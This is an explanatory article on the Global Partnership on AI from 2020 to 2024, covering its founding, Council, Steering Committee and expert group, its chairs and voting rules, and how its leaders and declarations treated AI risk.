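# Who led the Global Partnership on AI, 2020–2024: its Council, Steering Committee and expert group

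## How GPAI was founded and how its governing bodies worked

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI, pronounced "gee-pay") is an international initiative that brings governments and independent experts together to work on the responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI). Canada and France proposed it in 2018 and launched it with thirteen other founding members on 15 June 2020. From then until 2024, member governments sat in a Council, while experts from universities, companies, trade unions, civil society and international organisations formed the Multistakeholder Expert Group (MEG) and ran the projects. A Steering Committee linked the two. Each body had its own chair or co-chairs, so several people and countries could claim to lead GPAI at the same time, though their authority depended on the rules of each body.

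### From study group to partnership

The idea became public on 7 June 2018, just before Canada hosted the summit of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the two countries called for an "international study group" on AI. The group would include experts from government, science, industry and civil society, have a small permanent staff and work independently. A task force was to settle its scope and governance by the end of the year.

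By December the study group had become the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. That month the Prime Minister of Canada announced its mandate, under which the panel would write reports at its members' request, partly to "guide AI policy development". The French government's undated discussion draft, *International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, based the panel on countries that "commit to consider and advance" its conclusions. The draft also included most of GPAI's later structure: an annual high-level meeting, a steering committee of states, industry, scientists and civil society, a yearly plenary of experts, and a secretariat.

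Canada and France then tried to bring in the rest of the G7. *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), a Government of Canada news release of 16 May, lists Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, New Zealand and the European Union as parties that had expressed interest. Together with Canada and France, they included every G7 member except the United States. In the release, the Canadian government promised a formal launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. According to the chair's summary of the G7 digital ministers' meeting, the French presidency planned for the sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, to continue the talks until the summit.

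The G7 did not launch the partnership at its 2019 Biarritz summit. In the *Biarritz Strategy for an Open, Free and Secure Digital Transformation* (2019), the leaders only "acknowledge" the Global Partnership on AI, the project's new name, along with "other related initiatives". Canada and France continued with the project. In October 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced that two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montreal, and a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would support the partnership, according to the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of advanced economies, had adopted a Recommendation on AI that May.

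### Why the United States stayed out, and why it joined

*The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (Simonite, WIRED, January 2020) described the United States as "the lone holdout" in the G7. Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, objected that the group might be "too heavy-handed" and hold back the technology, and that it would probably duplicate the OECD's work, including AI principles that Washington had already endorsed. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, replied that without common rules Western countries risked importing a Chinese model of AI used to control the population. Simonite doubted that the body could constrain anyone, since its advice would not be legally binding and it would have no way to regulate companies.

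By late May 2020 the US position had changed. Michael Kratsios, the US chief technology officer, gave China as the main reason. He told Bloomberg that the partnership would be a check on China's approach to AI, and compared it with American efforts to limit Chinese influence over 5G networks (*U.S. Will Join G-7 AI Pact, Citing Threat From China*, 2020). As a second reason, he told the Associated Press that the negotiators had changed the group's scope and made clear that it would not be "a standard-setting or policy-making body" (interview in WIC News, *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, 2020).

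Both explanations come from the official who had to defend the decision, and he had good reason to present it as a concession won. The second has support in the documents, though. The 2018 mandate included a phrase about guiding AI policy development, but GPAI's later rules have no equivalent and exclude making high-level policy altogether. The tie to the OECD cannot have been enough on its own, because Macron had announced it three months before Parker repeated her complaint about duplication.

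On 28 May 2020 the G7 (2020) science and technology ministers agreed to launch the partnership and to make the response to COVID-19 part of its first work. The official launch came on 15 June, with the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Some press reports had treated 28 May as the launch, although Kratsios said at the time that the official launch was still several weeks away, according to Fox News' *US technology chief warns China twisting AI to target critics*. The fifteen founders were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. They set up four working groups of experts, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

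Membership nearly doubled in two and a half years:

- Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined on 4 December 2020, as the Polish government's *Poland joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* records, which made 19. The Council held its first meeting the same day.
- Belgium, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel and Sweden followed. They appear in the list of 25 members in the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)*.
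- Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye came in at the Tokyo summit of November 2022, where the ministers of GPAI (2022) welcomed them in a joint declaration. That made 29.

### What GPAI could work on

At the same summit, on 22 November 2022, the Council approved revised rules, GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), which governed the partnership until the merger of 2024. They kept its mandate focused on applying AI and on putting the OECD AI Principles into practice, "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". These principles are the values in the OECD's Recommendation, which every member had to endorse. The rules excluded national defence from GPAI's work, and membership created no legally binding rights or obligations.

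Working groups could recommend practical ways to use AI in line with the principles, and ministers could issue public statements based on the experts' work. One of the principles is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, so projects could address risk. GPAI's mandate did not cover treaties or binding safety standards.

### The Council

The Council of member governments set GPAI's direction and had "ultimate decision-making authority". It met in two forms. Ministers or their deputies met once a year as the Ministerial Council, normally at the annual summit. Officials from every member met three times a year as the Executive Council, and the chair could call extra meetings.

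Three member countries led the Council together. Each year the members elected an Incoming Chair by simple majority. That country became Lead Chair the next year and Outgoing Chair the year after. The Lead Chair ran the meetings, normally hosted the summit, and was the members' main public spokesperson. The Incoming Chair drafted the themes for the experts' work in the following year.

The ministers kept a few decisions for themselves: admitting new members, expelling members that failed to live up to the shared values, and approving the yearly themes and the creation of support centres. The Executive Council did more of the governing. It appointed the experts, approved their projects, set up and closed working groups, agreed the budget and gave directions to the Secretariat.

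### The Steering Committee

Governments and experts met as equals only in the Steering Committee, which had six seats for each.

| Government seats | Expert seats |
|---|---|
| Lead Chair of the Council | Chair of the MEG |
| Incoming Chair | Science |
| Outgoing Chair | Industry |
| Two members that the Executive Council chose | Civil society |
| One emerging or developing country that the Executive Council chose | Labour or trade unions |
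| | International organisations |

The Council's chair and the MEG's chair co-chaired the Steering Committee, which normally met twice a year. Its members had to gather the views of their whole side, governments or experts, and try to represent them. The committee assigned experts to working groups, put together the yearly Work Plan and proposed which working groups to open or close. Larger meetings, with every member country and all the working group co-chairs present, could discuss matters but not decide them.

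### The Multistakeholder Expert Group

Every GPAI expert belonged to the MEG. They served as individuals, not as representatives of a country or employer, and did not need to come from a member country. The Executive Council appointed them for renewable three-year terms on the Steering Committee's recommendation. Each member could nominate up to three people, and others could put themselves forward. The rules capped the number of experts at six times the number of members, or 174 for a membership of 29. If every member had nominated three people, they would have filled half of those places.

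GPAI did not pay its experts. Before the revision, its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) put their expected contribution at about six to eight hours a month.

The experts elected the MEG's chair each year by majority vote. A chair could be re-elected twice, for a maximum of three years. Experts from the public sector could belong to the MEG but not chair it. The MEG proposed themes, reviewed the working groups' output before it went to the Council, and wrote an annual report. Each working group chose its own co-chairs, also for one year with two possible re-elections, and could keep them longer if nobody else was willing to serve.

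### What changed in 2022

The main bodies were older than the 2022 rules. The organisation chart in GPAI's *General Introduction* (2020) already has a Council, a Steering Committee, an experts' plenary and the four working groups. The FAQ of November 2021 shows how they divided the work before the revision:

| | Before | From November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Ministers or deputy ministers | Ministers once a year, officials three times a year |
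| Steering Committee | Five government and six non-government seats | Six government and six expert seats |
| Applications to join | Steering Committee assessed them, Council decided | Executive Council assesses them, Ministerial Council decides, Steering Committee may send its views |
| Working groups | Steering Committee established them | Executive Council establishes them on the Steering Committee's proposal |
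| Experts | 100 to 150 | Up to six times the number of members |

In Tokyo, GPAI's ministers welcomed the revision as a way to strengthen dialogue between governments and experts and to open a path to project funding. It may well have helped with both, but on paper it also moved power towards governments. The experts lost their one-seat majority on the Steering Committee, and the committee could no longer make the first judgement on applicants or set up working groups itself. The FAQ is only a summary for the public, and not everything in the right-hand column was new practice. France, Japan and Canada, for instance, already held the three chair roles in 2022.

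### How a project won approval

An invented example shows how the 2022 rules worked together. Suppose the Data Governance Working Group wanted to test a data trust, in which a trustee manages data on behalf of the people it concerns. The group's mandate included "applied AI projects" (GPAI, 2025).

1. The project had to fit a theme. The MEG suggested themes for the coming year, the Incoming Chair turned them into a proposal, the Executive Council settled the text and the ministers approved it.
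2. The working group agreed on its project, by a two-thirds vote if need be, and sent it to the Steering Committee.
3. The Steering Committee combined it with the other groups' proposals in one Work Plan. It could alter the project, but had to consult the working group first.
4. The Executive Council approved the Work Plan, and the project with it.
5. The working group picked at least three experts as Project Leads, and one of the support centres helped them to carry the project out. If the centre wanted to bring in significant outside money or a major partner, it had to tell the Executive Council and the Steering Committee in advance. An objection from a single member country was enough to stop that collaboration.
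6. The group sent working drafts or progress reports to both bodies for comment. All the Project Leads had to approve the final text, which then went through the MEG to the Council.

Governments had far more control over which projects began than over the projects' conclusions. Officials could comment on a draft, but only the experts approved it and took responsibility for it. Each publication carried a disclaimer stating whose views it contained.

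### Counting the votes

GPAI's bodies normally decided by consensus. The Council and the Steering Committee voted only when someone objected, and then a decision usually needed two-thirds.

When all twelve Steering Committee seats were filled, a two-thirds majority was eight votes. The six governments and the six experts therefore each needed at least two votes from the other group to pass a decision, and any five members could block one.

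Empty seats could upset this balance. A seat without a candidate stayed vacant, and the rules do not specify whether two-thirds means two-thirds of all seats or of the people voting. If it means the people voting, the six government members could have passed a decision without any expert support once three expert seats were empty, by six votes to three.

A two-thirds majority of the full 29-member Council was 20 votes, so ten members could block any decision that required one. The seven G7 countries were too few to do this alone, but the twelve EU states on the Council and the EU, which had its own seat, could do it if they voted together. Electing an Incoming Chair took only 15 votes.

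The experts held six seats on the Steering Committee but had no vote in the Council. Five of them could block a Work Plan in the Steering Committee, but even all six could not make the Executive Council accept one. They did have one safeguard, because the Executive Council could close a working group only if the Steering Committee proposed it, which required at least two expert votes when every seat was full. The ministers could change the rules by a two-thirds vote, and they had to consult the Steering Committee but did not need its consent. The plan to merge GPAI with the OECD's AI work went through the same two levels of the Council. The Executive Council approved the text on 26 June 2024, according to the OECD (2024), and sent it to the ministers for their written approval.

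## The people and countries that held the chairs

Four countries chaired GPAI's Council from the partnership's launch in June 2020 to July 2024. Two people chaired the MEG in that period, one at a time, and each also co-chaired the Steering Committee with a government official.

| Council term | Country and minister | Government co-chair of the Steering Committee | MEG chair | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
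| 2020 to 11 November 2021 | Canada: François-Philippe Champagne (at the handover) | Jordan Zed | Joanna Shields, from November 2020 | Montreal, 4 December 2020 |
| 11 November 2021 to November 2022 | France: Cédric O (at the start) | Renaud Vedel | Joanna Shields | Paris, November 2021 |
| November 2022 to December 2023 | Japan: Hiroshi Yoshida, vice-minister | Yoichi Iida | Inma Martinez | Tokyo, 21–22 November 2022 |
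| From December 2023 | India: Jitin Prasada (at the July 2024 meeting) | Record unclear | Inma Martinez | New Delhi, 12–14 December 2023 |

### When each term began

Published lists of the chairs give different years for the same country. After Canada, each country took over the Council around the time of the summit it hosted, in November or December, and did most of its work as chair the following year. France therefore appears under 2021 in lists that go by summit and under 2022 in lists that go by the main year of the term.

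The handover to France is the most clearly documented. According to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021), Canada's innovation minister handed over the chair during the opening ceremony on 11 November. Cédric O, who had answered the American objections to the partnership in early 2020, became chair for 2021–2022.

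Japan took the chair at the Tokyo summit, which was held on 21 and 22 November 2022, according to ActuIA, a French news site on AI. It still held the chair in October 2023, when Martinez spoke at the Internet Governance Forum, the United Nations' yearly meeting on internet policy. Captions in the Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023) show that Martinez credited Japan with steering GPAI through a "very, very tough year".

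India's dates cause the most confusion. The country won the election for Council Chair in November 2022. It received more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes and was to serve as Incoming Chair in 2023 and Lead Chair in 2024, according to Digital India's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. PSU Watch's *India takes over Council Chair of Global Partnership on AI* mistakenly says that India "assumed the Chair" in November 2022. India Education Diary reported that Yoshida was among the guests as "outgoing chair" when Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the New Delhi summit on 12 December 2023. In GPAI's (2024) report on the July 2024 summit, Prasada wrote that India had completed six months as Council Chair. India therefore took over either at the December summit or at the new year, a difference of less than three weeks.

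Two other ministers, Ashwini Vaishnaw and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had represented India at the December summit. Prasada, by then minister of state for electronics and information technology, chaired the Ministerial Council on 3 July 2024. Yoshida spoke there for the Outgoing Chair, and Jelena Begović, Serbia's science minister, spoke for the Incoming Chair, according to the Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council held on 3rd July 2024* (2024).

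Serbia joined GPAI only in November 2022. According to the Government of Serbia, Begović announced that the country would hold the three chair roles in successive years, starting as Incoming Chair. *Serbia to chair Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, gives 2024 as the first of those years and 2025 as the year of the chairmanship. The ministers who met in New Delhi in July 2024 instead welcomed Serbia's election as Lead Chair for 2024–25. Both versions fit the usual calendar, because the ministers also expected Serbia to host a summit before the end of 2024.

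### The government co-chairs

In practice, ministers left the Steering Committee's work to senior officials. None of the three officials in the table was an AI researcher.

Jordan Zed, a lawyer, was director general for international affairs and internal trade at Canada's innovation department. He had earlier run the campaign that won Canada a place in the leadership of the Open Government Partnership, another body in which governments share power with outsiders, according to GPAI's *Jordan Zed*. That experience was useful preparation for a committee that had no established practices and whose membership was still growing. Zed later became assistant secretary to the cabinet for AI, according to Carleton University's *Jordan Zed*.

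Renaud Vedel came from the French interior ministry. He had spent nine years in the national police administration and then advised the prime minister on home affairs, security and intelligence. He turned to AI in 2018 and coordinated France's national AI strategy across the government from March 2020, according to GPAI's *Renaud Vedel*. France thus gave the seat to the person running its AI policy. ActuIA reported that the economy ministry was already advertising for a new coordinator before the Tokyo summit. The advertisement was for the national post, so it does not prove that Vedel left the Steering Committee early.

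Yoichi Iida had the longest record in international AI policy. In 2016 he chaired the G7 working group on digital policy, which proposed an international discussion on AI principles. In 2019 he chaired the G20 task force that endorsed the G20 AI Principles, which drew on the OECD's. He had also chaired the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy since January 2020, according to GPAI's *Yoichi Iida*. He therefore co-chaired GPAI while chairing a committee of the organisation that hosted its Secretariat. By 2025 he was a special policy adviser to Japan's communications minister, according to Asia Tech x Singapore's *Yoichi Iida*.

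Some lists show Iida in the seat for 2023–2024. He held it in October 2023, when Martinez introduced him as co-chair at the Internet Governance Forum, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *GPAI* (2023). But India became Lead Chair that December, and under the rules the seat should have passed to an Indian representative. The 2024 date may come from an outdated GPAI web page, or Iida may have stayed on for a while.

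The record is unclear on who held the government co-chair in the first half of 2024. The most likely Indian candidate is Abhishek Singh, a senior official at the electronics ministry. He spoke for the coming Indian presidency in October 2023, and in GPAI's report on the July 2024 summit he described India's work, as chair, on the organisation's future. But he signs in that report with only his government title, as do Vaishnaw, Prasada and S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior official.

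### Joanna Shields and Inma Martinez

The two expert posts, MEG chair and Steering Committee co-chair, changed hands only once. Joanna Shields won both in November 2020, according to *About JOANNA*, a page on her website. She held them for two years.

Shields had held executive posts at Google and Facebook, had been the UK's first minister for internet safety and security, and sat in the House of Lords. When she became MEG chair, she was running BenevolentAI, a company that uses machine learning to find new medicines. GPAI's *Baroness Joanna Shields* records that the UK had nominated her to GPAI as an expert on the use of AI against COVID-19. Her opening speech to the Montreal summit, *Why This Matters* (Shields, 2020), also began with the pandemic.

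Inma Martinez took over in late 2022. She had worked in investment banking and telecommunications before becoming a technology entrepreneur, and she advised Spain's economy ministry and working groups at the European Commission, according to GPAI's *Inma Martinez*. She had joined GPAI as an expert in 2021 and belonged to its working group on innovation and commercialisation. In late 2023 the experts confirmed her for a second year by acclamation, as she reported in her opening letter to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report 2023* (2023).

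Both chairs had made their careers mainly in business, unlike most of the experts they represented. Of the MEG's 150 experts in 2023, 56% came from science, 21% from industry, 8% from civil society and 2% from trade unions. The chairs' backgrounds gave them practice in dealing with ministers and companies, and much of a MEG chair's work was persuasion.

### The working group co-chairs

Below the MEG chair, the co-chairs of the working groups had most of the day-to-day contact with projects. Catherine Régis, who became co-chair of the responsible AI group in 2022, listed her tasks in H-pod's *Mila interviews Catherine Régis, the new co-chair of GPAI’s working group*. She was to suggest projects, lead plenary meetings, see to the make-up of the subgroups and publicise their progress. In late 2023 the eight co-chairs were:

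- **Responsible AI:** Régis, a law professor at the University of Montreal, and Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University.
- **Data governance:** Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data in the UK, and Maja Bogataj Jančič of the Intellectual Property Institute in Slovenia.
- **Future of work:** Matthias Peissner of the Fraunhofer Institute for Industrial Engineering in Germany, and Lucía Velasco, a Spanish policy fellow at the European University Institute.
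- **Innovation and commercialisation:** Laurence Liew, the director of AI Singapore, and Françoise Soulié, scientific adviser to Hub France IA.

Accounts of GPAI's early years usually name Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who founded the research institute Mila, as Chatila's first co-chair. The 2023 list does not show whether this is correct, because by then Régis held the post and Bengio was no longer among the group's experts. Régis also worked at Mila, so it is plausible that Régis succeeded Bengio.

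### Getting governments to use the experts' work

The country chairing the Council could put its own interests on the agenda fairly directly. According to Digital Watch's machine-written summary, Singh told the Internet Governance Forum that India would make "collaborative AI" a theme for 2024 and look into sharing computing power and datasets between countries. The July 2024 summit in New Delhi included a meeting on the subject with member governments, experts and companies.

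The MEG chair had no such leverage over governments. Experts could finish and publish a project without any member using the results. As early as November 2021, Champagne urged the other members to join Canada in using the experts' proposals and recommendations.

A year later, in GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, the experts themselves called for closer relations with governments. Their "overarching priority" for the Council and the Steering Committee was to review and strengthen those relations in 2023. They also asked each member to pick projects from the 2023 Work Plan to "adopt". A government could join a project's steering group, support others in putting the results into use, or both.

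In her foreword, Shields called for the experts to have more influence on what GPAI did. "We need to trust them, listen to them," she wrote, and let their knowledge guide the organisation. She called it vital for members to turn the research into practical action, and described the report as "a first humble step". The foreword was her last act as chair, since it also introduces Martinez as her successor.

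The wording is polite, and the experts did not accuse any government by name. But their first request, ahead of anything about AI, was for better relations, so they cannot have been content with the relations they had. The report also suggests why governments may have held back. Shields gave GPAI the job of upholding "global accountability" and setting standards for AI, although the United States had joined on the understanding that it would not set standards. Several of the recommendations were also vague. Without changing anything, a government could "consider" the merits of formal regulation or industry guidelines, as the experts asked, and "encourage" experiments with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyse data while revealing less of it.

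#### Martinez and the town hall

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks of the Tokyo summit, American representatives asked Martinez, the new MEG chair, for a quick analysis of generative AI, which produces text or images on request. In January 2023 she called together the support centres and the working group co-chairs and proposed an open meeting, which she called a town hall. At the meeting on 15 May, experts gave presentations, took members' questions and offered to answer more afterwards.

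Martinez chose the format to "bring down the barriers" between the two sides. In her letter in GPAI's 2023 report, she acknowledged that the experts could react because she happened to have a direct relationship with one of the members. That is a point in favour of an active chair, but it also means that the experts had no dependable channel of their own. Martinez asked for "a protocol" that would let them alert governments to new developments more easily.

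#### The Innovation Workshop

Her larger attempt was the Innovation Workshop in Montreal on 25 and 26 September 2023. CEIMIA, the Montreal support centre, had proposed such a workshop in earlier years without success, and Martinez wrote that the experts and the support centres had "fought hard" for it. The workshop was meant to involve governments while a project was still taking shape, so that they would have a reason to support it later.

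Before the event the organisers surveyed members on their problems and priorities. Government representatives and experts then worked in mixed teams, using a design method called the Double Diamond. A team first explores a broad set of problems and picks the most important ones, then collects as many solutions as it can and chooses among them. On the second day the teams drew up roadmaps and pitched their ideas to the others.

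The workshop drew 80 participants from 18 countries. They produced 44 proposals, mainly on education, safety, awareness, standards, and the assessment of AI systems, and rated the event 9 out of 10 on average. Two of the three planned tracks went ahead, both on generative AI and other disruptive advances. The organisers cancelled the third, on climate change, because too few people wanted to join, although climate was one of the four priorities the members had set for the experts.

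These are good figures for a first attempt, but they come from the organisers, who did not say how many of the 80 were government officials. Even if all 18 countries were members, 11 of the 29 members sent nobody, so the high marks are weak evidence of what those absent governments thought.

#### How far members responded

The Executive Council and the Steering Committee did make one concrete change. They approved a faster procedure for new projects, which a member could use if it wanted to adopt one of the ideas from Montreal. The consolidated Work Plan for 2024 had 25 projects, 12 of them new, and five of the new ones came from the workshop:

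- coordinating access to computing power
- a "GPAI Academy" to teach the public and AI specialists about the safe use of AI
- auditing whether AI developers comply with safety codes of conduct
- an online space for collaboration within GPAI
- the use of AI against climate change, in spite of the cancelled track.

A single project could combine several of the 44 proposals. The academy drew on seven, including a literacy campaign and a programme for young people.

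Adoption was slower. In November 2023 the experts presented the new projects as "open for immediate adoption", because the projects needed more money than the basic budget that Canada and France provided. As they had a year before, the experts asked members to consider which projects they would like to support. But Martinez wrote that experts had presented some of their answers to the problems of advanced AI to the US Congress and the European Commission, and that some had appeared in "Executive Orders and AI directives". She did not name the orders or directives, so the claim is hard to check.

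Members therefore gave the experts more of their time in 2023 and a quicker route for projects, but the experts were still looking for governments to take on the new projects. In the New Delhi declaration of July 2024 (GPAI, 2024), the members promised to enhance "member-expert collaboration" and, in the same paragraph, agreed to merge the MEG with the OECD's own network of AI experts.

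## What GPAI's leaders said and did about AI risk

In GPAI's first years, its leaders used "risk" to mean harm that people cause with AI or by building it carelessly, such as surveillance, discrimination and disinformation. After the release of ChatGPT, they began to describe advanced AI as a separate danger, and by July 2024 the ministers had added safety, security and malicious use to their list. They never listed the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. Only one group of experts addressed it, in a project called SAFE.

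### From surveillance to human rights, 2020–2022

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, whose country held the chair, opened the first Council meeting in December 2020 by talking about the pandemic. He praised BlueDot, a Toronto company that had used AI to spot and track COVID-19 early. In *Remarks by Prime Minister Justin Trudeau* (2020), he argued that innovation could solve problems but could also create new ones "when left unchecked". As examples of how to respond, he cited a Canadian privacy bill and Canada's action against violent and extremist content. paNOW's *Trudeau stresses digital tech's potential — and dangers — at global AI summit* (2020) led with the warning, although most of the speech was optimistic.

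President Emmanuel Macron, whose country was to chair the Council next, was more specific. In *Remarks by President Emmanuel Macron*, Macron (2020) named mass surveillance, discrimination, cybercrime and disinformation, and warned that technology without safeguards could weaken democracy. He told the experts that their work on biased algorithms and the bad use of data was already a way of preventing such harm, which gave the working groups an idea of risk they could act on. All of his examples involve people misusing a system or building it badly, rather than a system acting against its makers' wishes.

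Two years later, MEG chair Joanna Shields expressed a similar view in her foreword to the experts' 2022 report. She wrote that the task was to prevent people from using AI to undermine "freedom, human rights and equality". She also saw a danger in governments taking different approaches to AI, because their laws were already diverging.

Elsewhere in that report, the experts made the "societal implications" of foundation models a priority for future work. Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, and ChatGPT runs on one. Shields still counted 25 members in her foreword, so she wrote it before the Tokyo summit and the release of ChatGPT. The responsible AI group also wrote about aligning a system's goals with human values. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI use that phrase, but GPAI's experts were mainly concerned with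 whose values a system should reflect and who should help choose them.

### The town hall and the Hiroshima process

The American request for a quick analysis of generative AI led to the town hall of 15 May 2023, at which Inma Martinez, Shields's successor, brought experts and member governments together. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) has a summary of the members' questions:

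- Which risks did existing rules fail to cover, and should governments regulate the development of a model as well as its uses?
- Did models like the one behind ChatGPT need broader requirements, since people could adapt them to so many purposes?
- Who should be liable for harm, and how could people tell AI-generated content from human work?
- What would the technology do to democracy, safety and education?

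Some members asked for a definition of generative AI, so governments evidently had very different levels of knowledge. The experts recommended giving scientists and developers more resources, to complement commercial development. This advice was more about who should build AI than how to restrain it. The summary leaves out the experts' answers, so it is hard to judge how good the analysis was.

Four days later the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. In their communiqué they encouraged the OECD to consider analysing the effects of policy, and GPAI "to conduct practical projects". They also told their ministers to start the Hiroshima AI process, a series of talks on generative AI. The suggested topics, which RTÉ quoted, included governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

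Japan's position as chair of both the G7 and GPAI that year explains the G7's call better than the experts' town hall does. Yoichi Iida, the government co-chair of the Steering Committee, told the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto that Japan had put AI on the G7's agenda to connect GPAI's work with other international efforts, according to the transcript in Digital Watch. In their annual report, the experts presented the call as following their town hall, and the dates fit.

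GPAI had a limited part in the process. On 1 December, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) endorsed a framework with four elements: an OECD report on generative AI, guiding principles, a code of conduct for developers, and cooperation on projects. GPAI contributed to the last of these, alongside the OECD and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The three were already working with other partners on a Global Challenge, a contest for ways to build trust and counter disinformation. Entrants would submit ideas, and the best would get support to build prototypes and then test them in practice. The ministers had also used disinformation as their example in September, when the G7 (2023) proposed research on how to recognise disinformation produced with AI.

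Martinez told the Kyoto meeting that GPAI's experts were already working on "absolutely all of the points" in the G7's call. In her letter for the annual report, she counted 18 solutions to ten areas of concern, all of them still "in our pipeline". Some of the solutions fit the concerns only loosely. For example, she included sandboxes, which are supervised settings for trying out AI, although GPAI had not designed them for the most advanced models.

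Her best example was a proposal on detection. Alan Paic, the head of the Secretariat, explained that any developer releasing a new foundation model should have to provide a way to recognise text the model had produced. Martinez said that experts had presented the idea to the US Congress and that EU lawmakers were including it in amendments to the EU's AI Act. This was more specific than her letter's claim about unnamed orders and directives.

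### The charge of "auto-destruction"

Martinez's letter of November 2023 used stronger language about risk than any earlier statement by a MEG chair. She contrasted traditional AI, which was still bringing "extraordinary progress", with advanced AI, which had "exponentially increased" the technology's threatening effects. She then listed unequal treatment by algorithms, bias, neglect of different cultures' values, misinformation on a huge scale, and the declining mental health of young people on social platforms. Most of these harms were older than ChatGPT. Social media companies, for instance, had long used simpler systems to choose what young people see.

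She raised the more extreme fear near the end, where she wrote that neither governments nor the AI community had "good optics". Citizens blamed governments for reacting too late, she wrote, and AI researchers were accused of building a technology that might send the world into "auto-destruction mode". Martinez did not name the accusers or say whether they were right. She wrote that GPAI could prove the good intentions of both sides through "concrete and attainable solutions", and that an AI academy could make the public more aware of this.

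She therefore treated the charge as a problem of public trust. She may have had good reasons, since she was writing on behalf of 150 experts who were unlikely to agree on the subject, and she was asking governments to support their projects. But a minister reading the letter would not have learned whether GPAI's experts thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Two declarations from New Delhi

Prime Minister Narendra Modi was blunter when he opened the New Delhi summit on 12 December 2023, saying that AI could be the century's most important tool of development but could also "play the greatest role in destroying the 21st century". His examples were deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people), cyberattacks, data theft and terrorists with AI-equipped weapons. According to PMINDIA's *PM's address at the inauguration of GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), Modi called for a global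 framework, to be completed within a fixed time, with protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools". He also suggested an audit to classify AI tools as red, yellow or green according to their capabilities.

The declaration that the ministers approved the next day included little of this. The Indian minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar told reporters that the ministers met for four and a half hours and adopted the text unanimously, according to Rediff's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023). GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) contains no testing protocols, no deadline and nothing on terrorism. Weapons were already a difficult subject for GPAI because its rules excluded national defence.

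Seven months later the ministers issued a second declaration, GPAI (2024), at the July summit. The two differ on several points:

| | December 2023 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mis- and disinformation | On the list of risks | On the list of risks |
| Work | Unemployment | "Transforming the future of work" |
| Rights | Human rights, personal data, intellectual property | The same, with children's wellbeing |
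| Environment | Not on the list of risks | On the list of risks |
| Safety and security | A general aim | First on the list of risks |
| Malicious use | Absent | On the list of risks |
| Loss of human control | Absent | Absent |
| Action at home | Regulations, policies and standards, "as appropriate" | No equivalent |

In December the ministers committed to keep working on safe AI in their own countries. They also promised to adopt relevant GPAI projects, in line with each country's "contexts and priorities", and supported jointly developing frameworks for managing risk. These promises were weak because each government could decide what was appropriate or relevant.

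In July they named more dangers but promised less. They shared a commitment to trustworthy AI and closer cooperation, and reaffirmed the OECD and UNESCO recommendations on AI. They dropped the promise about work in their own countries, probably because most of the July declaration was about the merger with the OECD's AI work. Neither declaration requires governments to test advanced models or make developers do so, and neither sets a level of risk at which development should stop.

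The silence on control is harder to attribute to ignorance. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions unintended problems of control. GPAI's ministers referred to Bletchley in both of their declarations, and in December they acknowledged GPAI's contribution to it. Some of these ministers represented governments that had signed the Bletchley Declaration and so were willing to discuss control outside GPAI. Australia, for example, signed both the Bletchley text and a later one from Seoul, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

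### The 25 projects for 2024

GPAI is open to the criticism that it spent its effort on present harms and on getting people to use AI, and neglected extreme risks. The 2024 Work Plan is a good test, because the experts put it together a year after ChatGPT's release, when everyone in GPAI was talking about advanced AI. Judging by their titles, its 25 projects fall into six groups:

| Subject | Projects |
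|---|---|
| Jobs and workers | 6 |
| Business use, innovation and intellectual property | 5 |
| Environment, inclusion and responsible practice | 5 |
| Data, public algorithms and social media | 4 |
| Computing power, teaching and collaboration | 3 |
| Safety of advanced AI | 2 |

The two safety projects were SAFE and the proposed audit of AI developers, which still needed a government to adopt it. A few other projects could be classified differently, such as the academy, which was meant to teach safe use. But extreme risk was not a main subject of the plan under any reasonable classification.

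Five of the titles do mention generative AI or generative models, but three of those projects were about the technology's effects on work, including one on the labour market in South America and another that began with doctors. This side of the plan produced results quickly, and by December 2024 the future of work group had published at least five reports that year, on subjects from Latin American workers' views of generative AI to conditions in Amazon's warehouses, according to the OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*.

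GPAI's defenders can reply that its mandate was applied work. Members had asked for projects on a resilient society, climate change, human rights and health, and the experts delivered them. Warehouse workers whose employers use algorithms to set their pace have a problem now, and few other international bodies were running projects on it with both governments and trade unions. GPAI also could not have negotiated a treaty on dangerous models.

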